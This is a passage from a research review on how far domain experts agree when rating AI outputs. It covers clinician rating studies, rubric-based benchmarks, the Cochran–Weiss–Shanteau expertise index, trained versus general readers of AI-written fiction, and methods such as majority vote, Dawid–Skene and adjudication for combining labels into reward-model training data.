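The tasks also differ. Experts rating "boundaries" have to decide what good boundaries are, while a HealthBench criterion already specifies much of what they should look for. The yes-or-no format alone is a less convincing explanation, because with a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, C would have failed at least 92 percent of the responses and A would have passed nearly all of them.

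### Six diabetes specialists

A third study shows how strongly experts' agreement depends on the items they compare. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) recruited six senior British diabetes clinicians, each with over ten years' experience. The clinicians and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 answered the same patient questions about glucose readings. Three clinicians then scored each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They were not told who had written the answers, and none scored their own.

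The ICC for one clinician's overall score was 0.27, the same as for the psychiatrists. Agreement was lowest on clinical accuracy (0.09) and adherence to guidelines (0.10), and highest on empathy and actionability (0.32 each). One would expect the reverse if experts agreed most about things they can check.

The low ICC for accuracy may partly reflect how similar the answers were in accuracy. The chatbot's average lead was 0.56 points for accuracy, compared with 1.06 for empathy.

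Much of the agreement also seems to come from the contrast between the chatbot and the clinicians. The ICC for overall quality was only 0.15 among the chatbot's answers and 0.05 among the clinicians' answers. Raters who guessed the source of an answer were right 87.5 percent of the time. The raters agreed that the chatbot's answers were better than the clinicians', but they hardly agreed on which clinician's answer was better. A developer ranking several similar models would be in the same position as someone ranking the clinicians' answers.

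Some of the disputes were about facts. Raters could leave a comment explaining why they had flagged an answer as unsafe, and 15 of the 23 comments concerned whether a patient's weight met the National Health Service rules for a GLP-1 drug. Guo and colleagues suggest that clinicians trained in different systems may apply different prescribing criteria. A developer could resolve such a dispute by including the current rule in the case materials.

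### What rubrics achieve

The most common remedy for disagreement is a more detailed rubric, which can remove almost all of it under the right conditions. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Google DeepMind in which AI agents produce professional documents, such as a report on which council buildings suit solar panels. An expert spent three to eight hours preparing each task, including a model solution and an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria, and a second expert reviewed it.

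For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded the same AI-generated document. Any two experts gave the same verdict on 99.8 percent of criteria. Chance can't explain this, since only about two-thirds of the verdicts were passes, and the chance-corrected agreement was 0.996. The researchers had narrowed the study to the criteria with the most weight and removed some that good documents passed easily.

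Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity because the criteria specify objective checks, such as a calculated value, a permitted margin of error or a required field. Each criterion states the answer to look for, and almost all include the author's justification, so the graders had little left to judge. The expert who wrote the list had already decided what a good report must contain and how much each item should count. The 99.8 percent agreement doesn't show that another expert would have written the same list.

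The disagreement returns when experts write their own rubrics. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced graders of business-school cases to evaluate AI answers, as a check on the automated grading in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. All three saw the same case, question and model solution, but each wrote a separate rubric before reading the answer. On the ten answers that all three graded, 14 of the 30 pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Ten answers are too few to estimate agreement precisely, but the graders clearly disagreed about what to look for.

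Even when competent annotators share a rubric, a bad one can lead them to the wrong answer. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better response in each of 100 pairs. They matched the benchmark's answers 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people and 61 percent with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model.

Dividing a judgement into criteria does not guarantee agreement on each one. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' answers to tasks that tested reasoning about online sources. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. The researchers suggest that the economics graders had different expectations of what students should write.

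A developer who keeps only the criteria on which graders agree can change what the score measures. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature marked 30 essays with a 100-point rubric. The essays by language models scored higher in total, mainly on formal features and organisation. Students' essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, where the markers agreed only weakly. Dropping those criteria would have made the scores more reliable, but it would also have widened the models' lead.

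Rubrics work well when the developer can state in advance what a correct output contains, so using one to grade a tax calculation loses very little. For a reply to a suicidal user, the disagreement moves to the earlier decision about which criteria to include, and high agreement in the later scoring can hide it.

### Error or information

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat variation between professionals as a flaw. If two doctors give the same patient different advice, the patient's care depends on who is on duty, and at least one of the doctors could have done better. On this view, a developer should find and reduce the causes of disagreement.

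According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that it is a mistake to assume every item has one true label, and that disagreement can reveal ambiguous material, vague guidelines or real differences between annotators. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation in human labels is partly a property of the task and not just noise, which would mean that forcing a single answer discards evidence.

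Both views can be right about different items, and developers can err by averaging away a real difference of opinion or by preserving a factual mistake. If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a mildly over-directive reply with a partial disclaimer. That matches neither psychiatrist's opinion and probably doesn't describe the response. But if a clinician has misremembered a prescribing rule, keeping the resulting label as a legitimate perspective could teach a model to give patients false information.

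Several tests would help to tell the two apart:

| Test | Result that suggests error | Result that suggests a real difference of view |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge the same items again weeks later | They often reverse their own answers | They repeat their answers and still differ from colleagues |
| The developer adds missing facts or rules | Agreement rises | Agreement stays the same |
| Several experts from each school of thought judge the items | Members of the same school agree no more than others | Members of the same school agree more |
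| Experts read one another's reasons, then judge again in private | Someone recognises an oversight | They understand the reasons but keep their answers |

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start scoring, which would make the third test possible. An outlook recorded in advance is better evidence than one that emerges in an interview afterward. The developer would also need several people with each outlook, which the Jafari panel lacked.

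By these criteria, C's scores for boundaries are good evidence of a real difference of view, because C applied one standard to hundreds of responses and could state it. The disputes about GLP-1 drugs look more like error. Disagreement over an incomplete message is harder to classify. It may not reflect a mistake by either physician, but it shows the developer that the item needs more detail.

Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unclassified because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40 percent of the variation they could not explain. They base this estimate on pathologists who repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53 percent of the time. Atypia is an unusually difficult category, so it may be a poor guide to typical cases.

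If physicians reversed 10 percent of their own judgements, occasion noise would account for nearly half of the disagreement in HealthBench, and if they reversed about 21 percent, it would account for almost all of it. Measuring the reversal rate directly would take little work. If each of the 186 physicians regraded four randomly chosen cases, the 744 repeats would be enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

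## Judging expertise where there is no correct answer

A developer can rank annotators by how often they are right when questions have checkable answers, but has only the annotators' judgements when they rate a short story or a reply to a grieving user. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because it also arises in grading essays and sentencing burglars.

### From agreement to discrimination

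The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1974 that experts should at least give the same judgment when they see a case again, and should agree with other experts. The first condition is hard to dispute, since a radiologist who reads one scan in two incompatible ways is wrong at least once. The second is reasonable when a question has one right answer, because everyone who knows the answer will give it. When there is no right answer, agreement may only mean that the experts learned the same conventions. Testing for agreement also requires a group of known experts for comparison, and anyone who notices something the group has missed will fail the test.

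Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, kept consistency but replaced agreement with discrimination, the same pair of criteria that the ITU uses to exclude listeners. Their measure, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index, divides discrimination by inconsistency:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{m\sum_i(\bar x_i-\bar x)^2\,/\,(n-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2\,/\,n(m-1)}$$

The annotator scores each of n items m times. The jth score for item i is x_ij, the average score for that item is x̄_i, and the average of all scores is x̄. The top line measures how far apart the annotator places different items, and the bottom line measures how much the annotator's scores for the same item vary.

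Suppose two lawyers score four memos from 0 to 10 and score them again a month later. A third person, who knows no law, gives each memo one point per page.

| | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Page counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A, 2 pages | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Memo B, 4 pages | 4, 5 | 7, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Memo C, 6 pages | 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 |
| Memo D, 8 pages | 8, 9 | 8, 6 | 8, 8 |
| Discrimination | 13.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
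| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CWS index | 26.7 | 0.67 | Infinite |

Lawyer 1 changes her score by a point each time but clearly separates the memos. Lawyer 2's scores for the same memo vary more than expected, given how his scores differ between memos. With many items, someone scoring at random would get an index of about 1, so a developer has no reason to think Lawyer 2 can tell these memos apart.

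The index needs only one person's scores, so a developer could calculate it for the only available expert in a rare speciality. With two scores per item, the ICC for one person's repeated scores equals (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1), which is 0.93 for Lawyer 1.

### The page counter's perfect score

A rater who only counts pages gets the best possible score on Weiss and Shanteau's index. Larrick and Feiler make the same objection in *Expertise in Decision Making* with the example of an astrologer, who can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars while making predictions unrelated to what happens. Weiss and Shanteau describe their index as only a partial definition of expertise. A low score is a good reason not to rely on someone's individual ratings, but raters can score well without responding to quality.

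Controlling for length, as *JudgmentBench* did, would expose a judge who rates work by its length, but developers can control only for the shortcuts they think of.

Automated judges can be almost perfectly consistent and still agree only weakly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of answers, and the other did so for 92.3 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people.

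The index has had mixed results with people. In one experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards marked targets. Researchers ranked the golfers by the index, using only how far each ball travelled, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with a ranking by accuracy. A ranking by how close each golfer came to the group's average distance had a higher correlation, 0.89. But the golfers could all see the same target, so the group's average was a good guide to the right distance. With a story, it is unclear whether the judges are all applying the same standard.

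In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups' scores on the expertise index did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. The index may have failed to measure the pilots' expertise, or flying may not teach people to rate written scenarios numerically.

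### When experience produces skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why decision researchers and cognitive scientists had reached different conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on more static subjects, such as physics. Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task. Experts tend to do well when problems are predictable and repetitive, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out how their decisions turned out.

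Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009, although they came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of experienced professionals. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns that connect what the expert sees with what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those patterns through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because weather patterns recur and forecasters learn the next day whether it rained.

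Experts who rate single model outputs meet these conditions for some parts of the job but not for others:

| Judgement | Regular pattern to learn | Feedback during the expert's career |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer contains a dangerous dose | Strong | Drug references, pharmacists' corrections and patients' reactions |
| Whether a reply will help a distressed person | Partial | Patients who come back, but not those who don't |
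| Whether a brief will persuade a judge | Partial | A ruling months later that also depends on the facts |
| Whether a story is well written | Depends on the reader | The opinions of teachers, editors and readers |

Annotation gives experts very little feedback. An oncologist chooses between two answers and moves to the next pair without learning what either answer would have done for a patient. Any feedback she gets is usually about whether she passed a planted test item or agreed with her colleagues. After a year she may be much better at predicting the developer's answer key, which is not the skill the developer wanted.

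Habits an expert learned during her career may also mislead her. Before chatbots, a clear and confident medical letter was reasonable evidence that its writer knew the subject. A language model can write equally well about a treatment it has invented, so a doctor who still relies on good prose will trust the wrong answers. Developers could help her unlearn this habit by showing her, soon after each choice, any factual errors that checks uncovered. They can't provide such feedback on tone or style, because no later event shows which choice was right.

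### Choosing experiments by preference and by result

Research judgement is a useful test case because researchers have recently measured it both with and without using outcomes. Baig, Joren and Benton used expert preferences in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

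Before discussion, two researchers' scores implied the same preference 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussing pair was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of answers whose scores were at least two points apart. On the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, other researchers' scores matched the chosen answers an estimated 77 percent of the time.

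Baig and colleagues call this 77 percent the accuracy of human experts, but it measures agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The best AI model matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, and the data can't show whether the model or the researchers had better judgement on the other 40 percent. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* found that reviewers' opinions of a proposal can change once the work is done.

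In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured outcomes instead. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or teaching a model to resist hostile prompts. The participants, who were people or AI models, decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote the code and ran them. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. The researchers then scored the resulting system on test data the participant had never seen.

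Jaffe and Sherburn compared participants by how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a much stronger finding than a preference for the model's plans would have been, because the model's experiments led to better measured results for the same computing time.

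Researchers who have outcomes can also see which working habits accompany success. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. A panel asked only for its preferences might have liked either approach.

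On the four TasteVal problems that Jaffe and Sherburn used for a follow-up, Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human experts (a multiplier of 1.12), but on TASTE its performance was indistinguishable from chance. The subjects differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that predicting what experts like and choosing productive experiments are separate abilities.

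TasteVal was possible because Jaffe and Sherburn designed problems that met Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Scoring was accurate and usually took less than ten minutes, so participants could learn from one experiment before choosing the next. When the researchers hid the scores and the scoring method in the follow-up, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. With four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but it would be expected if feedback matters. TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether someone can recognise which problems are worth solving. Researchers still depend largely on opinion to judge that.

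### Trained writers and general readers

Fiction has no equivalent of TasteVal's test data, so the result depends on whom the developer asks. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how 28 writers and 516 general readers judged the same pairs of texts. Almost all the writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The researchers recruited the general readers, who had college degrees, through Prolific in the United States and Britain.

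The 28 writers first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage.

Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written what, and nobody judged their own work. For writing quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style. Everyone had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

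In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of the living authors, excluding from the training text the passages that the writers had imitated. Readers compared one passage from each version with three human ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, this is

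$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For the quality of prompted AI text, the trained readers' ratio was 0.13. This corresponds to choosing the human passage 73 percent of the time, or a little under three times as often as the AI one, although the researchers describe it as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. For prompted text, the table shows percentages converted from the ratios in this way. For fine-tuned text, it shows the researchers' own percentage estimates, which fit the same formula.

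| AI text and question | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Kappa, trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the AI was prompted without fine-tuning, trained readers clearly preferred the human writing for quality, while general readers preferred the AI's by a smaller but statistically significant margin. General readers had no significant preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text for both quality and style, and general readers did so more strongly.

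The result for fine-tuned text comes from only 30 AI passages, one per author and none longer than a page or two, so it doesn't show that readers would prefer a whole AI novel. But the reversal was widespread, with the AI passage winning most comparisons of writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

### What each group rewards

The written explanations give one clue to why the groups differed. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed explanations from the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was easy to follow or moved them. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. But explanations are weak evidence of what caused a choice, as the experiment with swapped responses showed. Creative writing courses also teach people how to talk about fiction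 as well as how to judge it.

Measurements of the text provide evidence independent of what readers wrote. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly Pangram rated a prompted passage as AI writing, the less often trained readers chose it, but general readers showed no such pattern.

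The density of clichés accounted for 16 percent of this effect among trained readers, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25 percent. The rest is unexplained. Trained readers may have noticed other faults, or they may have marked passages down because they suspected AI had written them.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for broader differences using 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier datasets. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher, then recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

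When the researchers sorted the readers into two groups by these contributions, one group consisted mainly of people without literary training, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. The other consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, for whom variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional variation mattered more. The sorting program had no information about who was an expert.

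Readers' preference for AI writing also varied greatly across the datasets:

| Readers | Human writing they compared with AI | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Five short stories | 23.0% |
| 6 critics and scholars | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

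In the table, the human writing gets stronger from top to bottom as the readers become more expert, so expertise may not be what turns readers against AI writing. The business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker* if they had read it. Marco and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because their experts and general readers judged different stories. If the stories in one dataset hardly vary in vocabulary, vocabulary can't help predict anyone's choices there. Some of the differences they attribute to readers may therefore come from the texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon provide better evidence that training matters, because both of their groups read the same pairs.

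### Better perception, shared taste or a different audience

The split over prompted AI text has at least three interpretations, and each would lead a developer to choose different annotators.

Experts may perceive qualities that other people miss. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Their companions laugh at both, until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. If trained readers are like these tasters, a developer should hire them even to judge writing meant for the public, since general readers would presumably object to the same faults if they noticed them.

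The link with clichés supports this view, because software can count clichés without relying on anyone's taste. The reversal after fine-tuning also supports it, since readers who dislike a fault should stop objecting once it is gone. But general readers may have noticed the clichés and not minded them. A researcher could test this by highlighting the clichés in both passages and asking general readers to choose again. If many changed their minds, they had probably missed something they care about.

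Experts may instead share a taste acquired in training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how American writing programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and then turned to "find your voice". Readers might agree with their classmates but disagree with people who trained in a different decade. The 28 trained readers in these experiments came from a small number of programmes and had also written the human passages, so they were judging work by people with very similar training.

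The fine-tuning result fits this explanation equally well. A model trained on prize-winning novels would learn to write the way these programmes admire. But Pron's critics, who included editors and scholars, also preferred the human writing, which suggests that the taste is not peculiar to writing students. A better test would be to have the same pairs judged by editors of romance or crime fiction, or by writers who trained in another country. Even if they disagreed with the original panel, the panel might still have learned from its training to notice real features of the text. The disagreement would then be about how much those features matter.

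The third possibility is that the right judge depends on who the output is for. A company that sells bedtime stories to the public has good reason to ask the public, while a company that sells a drafting tool to literary novelists should ask novelists. The experiments partly support this view, because they show that the choice of judges matters. A reward model trained on the general readers' quality labels would favour prompted AI text over the writers' work, and one trained on the writers' labels would do the opposite. But no experiment can establish that a product ought to please its users instead of meeting a professional standard.

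The audience's preference is also a poor guide when people can't see what is at stake. A cancer patient may prefer an answer with the wrong dose because it is shorter and kinder. A developer could ask oncologists about the treatment and patients about the tone, and record the two judgements separately. This is harder with fiction, because it is unclear who could say which parts of a story are technical.

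Finding a suitable audience also takes care. The general readers on Prolific had college degrees, came from two countries and had perfect approval records. They were also paid to compare short extracts, which is different from choosing a book to read for pleasure.

People's preferences can also depend on what they know about a text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had chosen AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing, and some began to see the value of writing in the author's process and intentions. A developer who wants to follow the writers' preferences would have to decide whether to use the choices they made blind or their later opinions.

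### Why the experts' higher agreement does not decide it

The trained readers' kappa for the quality of prompted text was 0.41, five times that of the general readers. Two trained readers would agree on between 70 and 77 percent of pairs, depending on how the researchers coded the choices, while two general readers would agree on about 55 percent. The trained readers may have been detecting real differences in quality while the general readers were guessing, but agreement alone does not establish this.

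But all three interpretations predict this gap. People who perceive the same quality will agree, and so will people who attended similar courses. If the right judge depends on the audience, the gap means only that one audience has more uniform tastes than the other.

The experts also continued to agree with each other when their verdict changed, with a kappa of 0.41 when they preferred human writing and 0.67 when they preferred the fine-tuned model's. If their agreement proves that they can recognise quality, then the fine-tuned model wrote better passages than graduates of leading writing programmes. The writers' reactions in the interviews suggest that many would resist that conclusion.

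A group's verdict can still be useful when agreement between individuals is low. If kappa is a rough measure of one reader's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of the three trained readers who judged each prompted pair, and 0.62 for the average of the 19 general readers. By this estimate, the two groups' verdicts about which AI passages compared best with the human ones were almost equally repeatable.

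The general readers could have strong preferences and still produce this low figure if they were split into two equal camps with different tastes. If members of the same camp agreed on 77 percent of pairs and members of different camps on 33 percent, overall agreement would be 55 percent, which is what the general readers' kappa implies. Agreement within each camp would then be as high as among the trained readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, but they did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so they can't rule out guessing.

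## Combining expert labels and using them as the standard for models

After choosing its experts, a developer has to turn their labels into something a model can learn from, and the method can change the result. Suppose three oncologists compare two responses to a patient on the seven-option scale described at the start. Two choose −1, a slight preference for response 1, because it is easier to follow. The third chooses +3, a strong preference for response 2, because response 1 recommends a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient takes.

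### Majority vote and averaging

A majority vote favours response 1, but the average score of +0.33 favours response 2. The rule used for NVIDIA's dataset would discard the pair because the scores are more than two points apart.

Majority voting works well if each item has one right answer, every expert is equally likely to find it, and experts make their mistakes independently. If each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of three is right 90 percent of the time. That figure combines unanimous votes, which are right 98 percent of the time, with split votes, which are much weaker. If each expert is right with probability p, the chance that a two-to-one majority is right is

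$$\frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2} = p$$

When a panel of three experts splits two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the two matching votes, so the majority label is no more reliable than a single expert's label. In practice it is probably less reliable, since experts tend to split on harder items.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when most people get a question wrong. Surge AI's *The Pitfalls of Inter-Rater Reliability in Data Labeling and Machine Learning* gives the example of a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Annie, who is looking at someone unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Annie is married, but fewer than 20 percent of people get it right. If each person has a 20 percent chance of being right, a majority vote of three people is right about 10 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five about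 6 percent.

Averaging reflects how strongly each expert feels. It assumes that one response is better by some true amount and that all experts use the scale in the same way. Here the average favors the safer response only because the third oncologist chose an extreme score. If she used extreme scores for everything, her scores would also outweigh her colleagues' on matters of style. A developer can rescale each expert's scores to have the same spread, but this would also weaken her justified warnings.

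### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an alternative in 1979, which estimates the hidden right answers and each annotator's error rates together. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) sets out the calculation for two annotators. With more annotators, the probability that k is the right answer to an item is

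$$p(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_i C^{(i)}_{k,\ell_i}$$

where π_k is how common answer k is overall, ℓ_i is the label annotator i gave, and C⁽ⁱ⁾ is a table of how often annotator i gives each label when each answer is right. A program finds these numbers by repetition:

1. It guesses the right answers, often by majority vote.
2. It treats the guesses as correct and works out each annotator's error rates.
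3. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method can favour a minority with a good record. For example, two oncologists who are each right an estimated 70 percent of the time might choose response 1, while a third who is right an estimated 95 percent of the time chooses response 2. If both answers are equally common, the relative weights are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 for response 1 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 for response 2, which gives response 2 a 78 percent chance of being right.

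But the method "estimates annotator reliability from disagreement" (*Calibrate, Don't Curate*, 2026), so an annotator's record depends on how often the others agree with her. Suppose the third oncologist is always right, while the other two rely on the same outdated drug reference, which is wrong on 20 percent of pairs. Each of those two also departs from the reference at random on 2.5 percent of pairs.

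| | Actually right | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists 1 and 2 | 78.5% | 97.5% |
| Oncologist 3 | 100% | 80% |

With these estimates, the method gives response 1 a 99.7 percent chance of being right. It underrates the only reliable expert and assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than a simple vote would justify. Collecting more labels would not help, because the labels look exactly as they would if the reference were correct and the third oncologist made random mistakes on a fifth of pairs.

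The calculation fails because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that automated judges violate this assumption because they share training data, designs and prompts. Experts who attended the same courses or consult the same chatbot could violate it too.

The method does well when the assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators and found it six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when none of the annotators was adversarial. The simulated votes were independent, so the test could not show how the method performs when annotators share a mistake.

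Developers can use outside evidence to correct the estimates. The GitHub study, which used two language models as annotators, started the calculation from 400 human labels. Similarly, a developer could have someone check a sample of the oncologists' pairs against a current drug reference, which would show that the third oncologist was right.

Other problems arise when the method's assumptions do not fit the task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that Dawid–Skene has no term for an item's difficulty, so disagreements caused by a hard item can be counted as annotator error. The related model GLAD adds one, but assumes that an annotator's errors are equally likely in every direction. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining automated judges, treats quality as continuous rather than divided into fixed classes. It shows that when quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene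 has an error that more items cannot remove, so a plain average may remain more accurate.

### Adjudication

In adjudication, people discuss a disputed item or refer it to a senior reviewer. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes an elaborate version used to build a benchmark for Chinese-language reward models. Two of 29 professional annotators judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90 percent agreement. Where they differed, they discussed the case and settled it by "established annotation guidelines rather than personal judgment". Serious disputes that remained went to the data delivery team, then the operations team, and finally the algorithm developers.

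This would probably work well for the drug interaction. The third oncologist could point it out, the others could look it up, and all three would choose response 2. The minority view would win because there was a good reason for it, and none of the statistical methods can take reasons into account.

If the oncologists disagreed about how frankly to discuss the odds of survival, the same process would change what the label means. A guideline favouring frankness would settle the dispute, but the label would then record how to apply the developer's policy rather than what the oncologists preferred. If the guidelines didn't cover the question, the decision could fall to engineers who know less about cancer care than any of the annotators. Either way, the final data would show one agreed answer.

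The CHEEMS guidelines also leave some choices open. Annotators first scored each response against set criteria, then compared responses with equal scores by overall user preference, without detailed criteria. A dispute about one of these comparisons would be hard to settle without personal judgement.

Detailed rules can also produce agreement on a result that few outsiders would accept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers classified television programmes by level of violence. The researchers achieved high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

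Wen and colleagues had to reconcile conflicting comparisons. Annotators ranked five responses to each prompt in overlapping groups of three. When the preferences formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a program treated those responses as tied. About 20 percent of the human judgements on public prompts conflicted with the final rankings, as did 22 percent on requests from real users. Treating the responses as tied is reasonable if they are similar in quality, but a single mistake can also create a circle. If an annotator mistakenly prefers the worst of five responses to the best, the program can rank all five as equal.

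### Keeping every label

A developer can also keep the split, recording that two-thirds of the oncologists chose response 1 and one-third chose response 2. To train a reward model on this, it replaces the single winning label with a weighted loss:

$$L = -\tfrac23\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac13\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the score of response 1 minus the score of response 2. The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) is two-thirds, which happens when Δ is about 0.69. If the developer trained only on the majority's choice, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew, just as it would for a unanimous panel. Entering the three votes as three separate comparisons has the same effect as the weighted loss.

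This method doesn't need a single right answer, but the proportions don't show why the experts disagreed. The reward model would still learn to score the reply with the dangerous interaction higher. Three votes are also weak evidence of what the wider profession prefers. If two of three randomly chosen oncologists prefer a response, the share of all oncologists who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

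| Method | Result for the disputed pair | Assumption about the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Response 1 | There is one, and all experts are equally likely to find it |
| Average | Response 2, narrowly | One response has a true lead, which experts measure on the same scale |
| Dawid–Skene, with the shared outdated reference | Response 1, with 99.7% confidence | There is one, and experts make independent errors about it |
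| Adjudication | Response 2, if the others accept the correction | Discussion or the guidelines can settle it |
| Every label kept | Two-thirds for response 1, one-third for response 2 | There need not be one |

### How label errors affect a reward model

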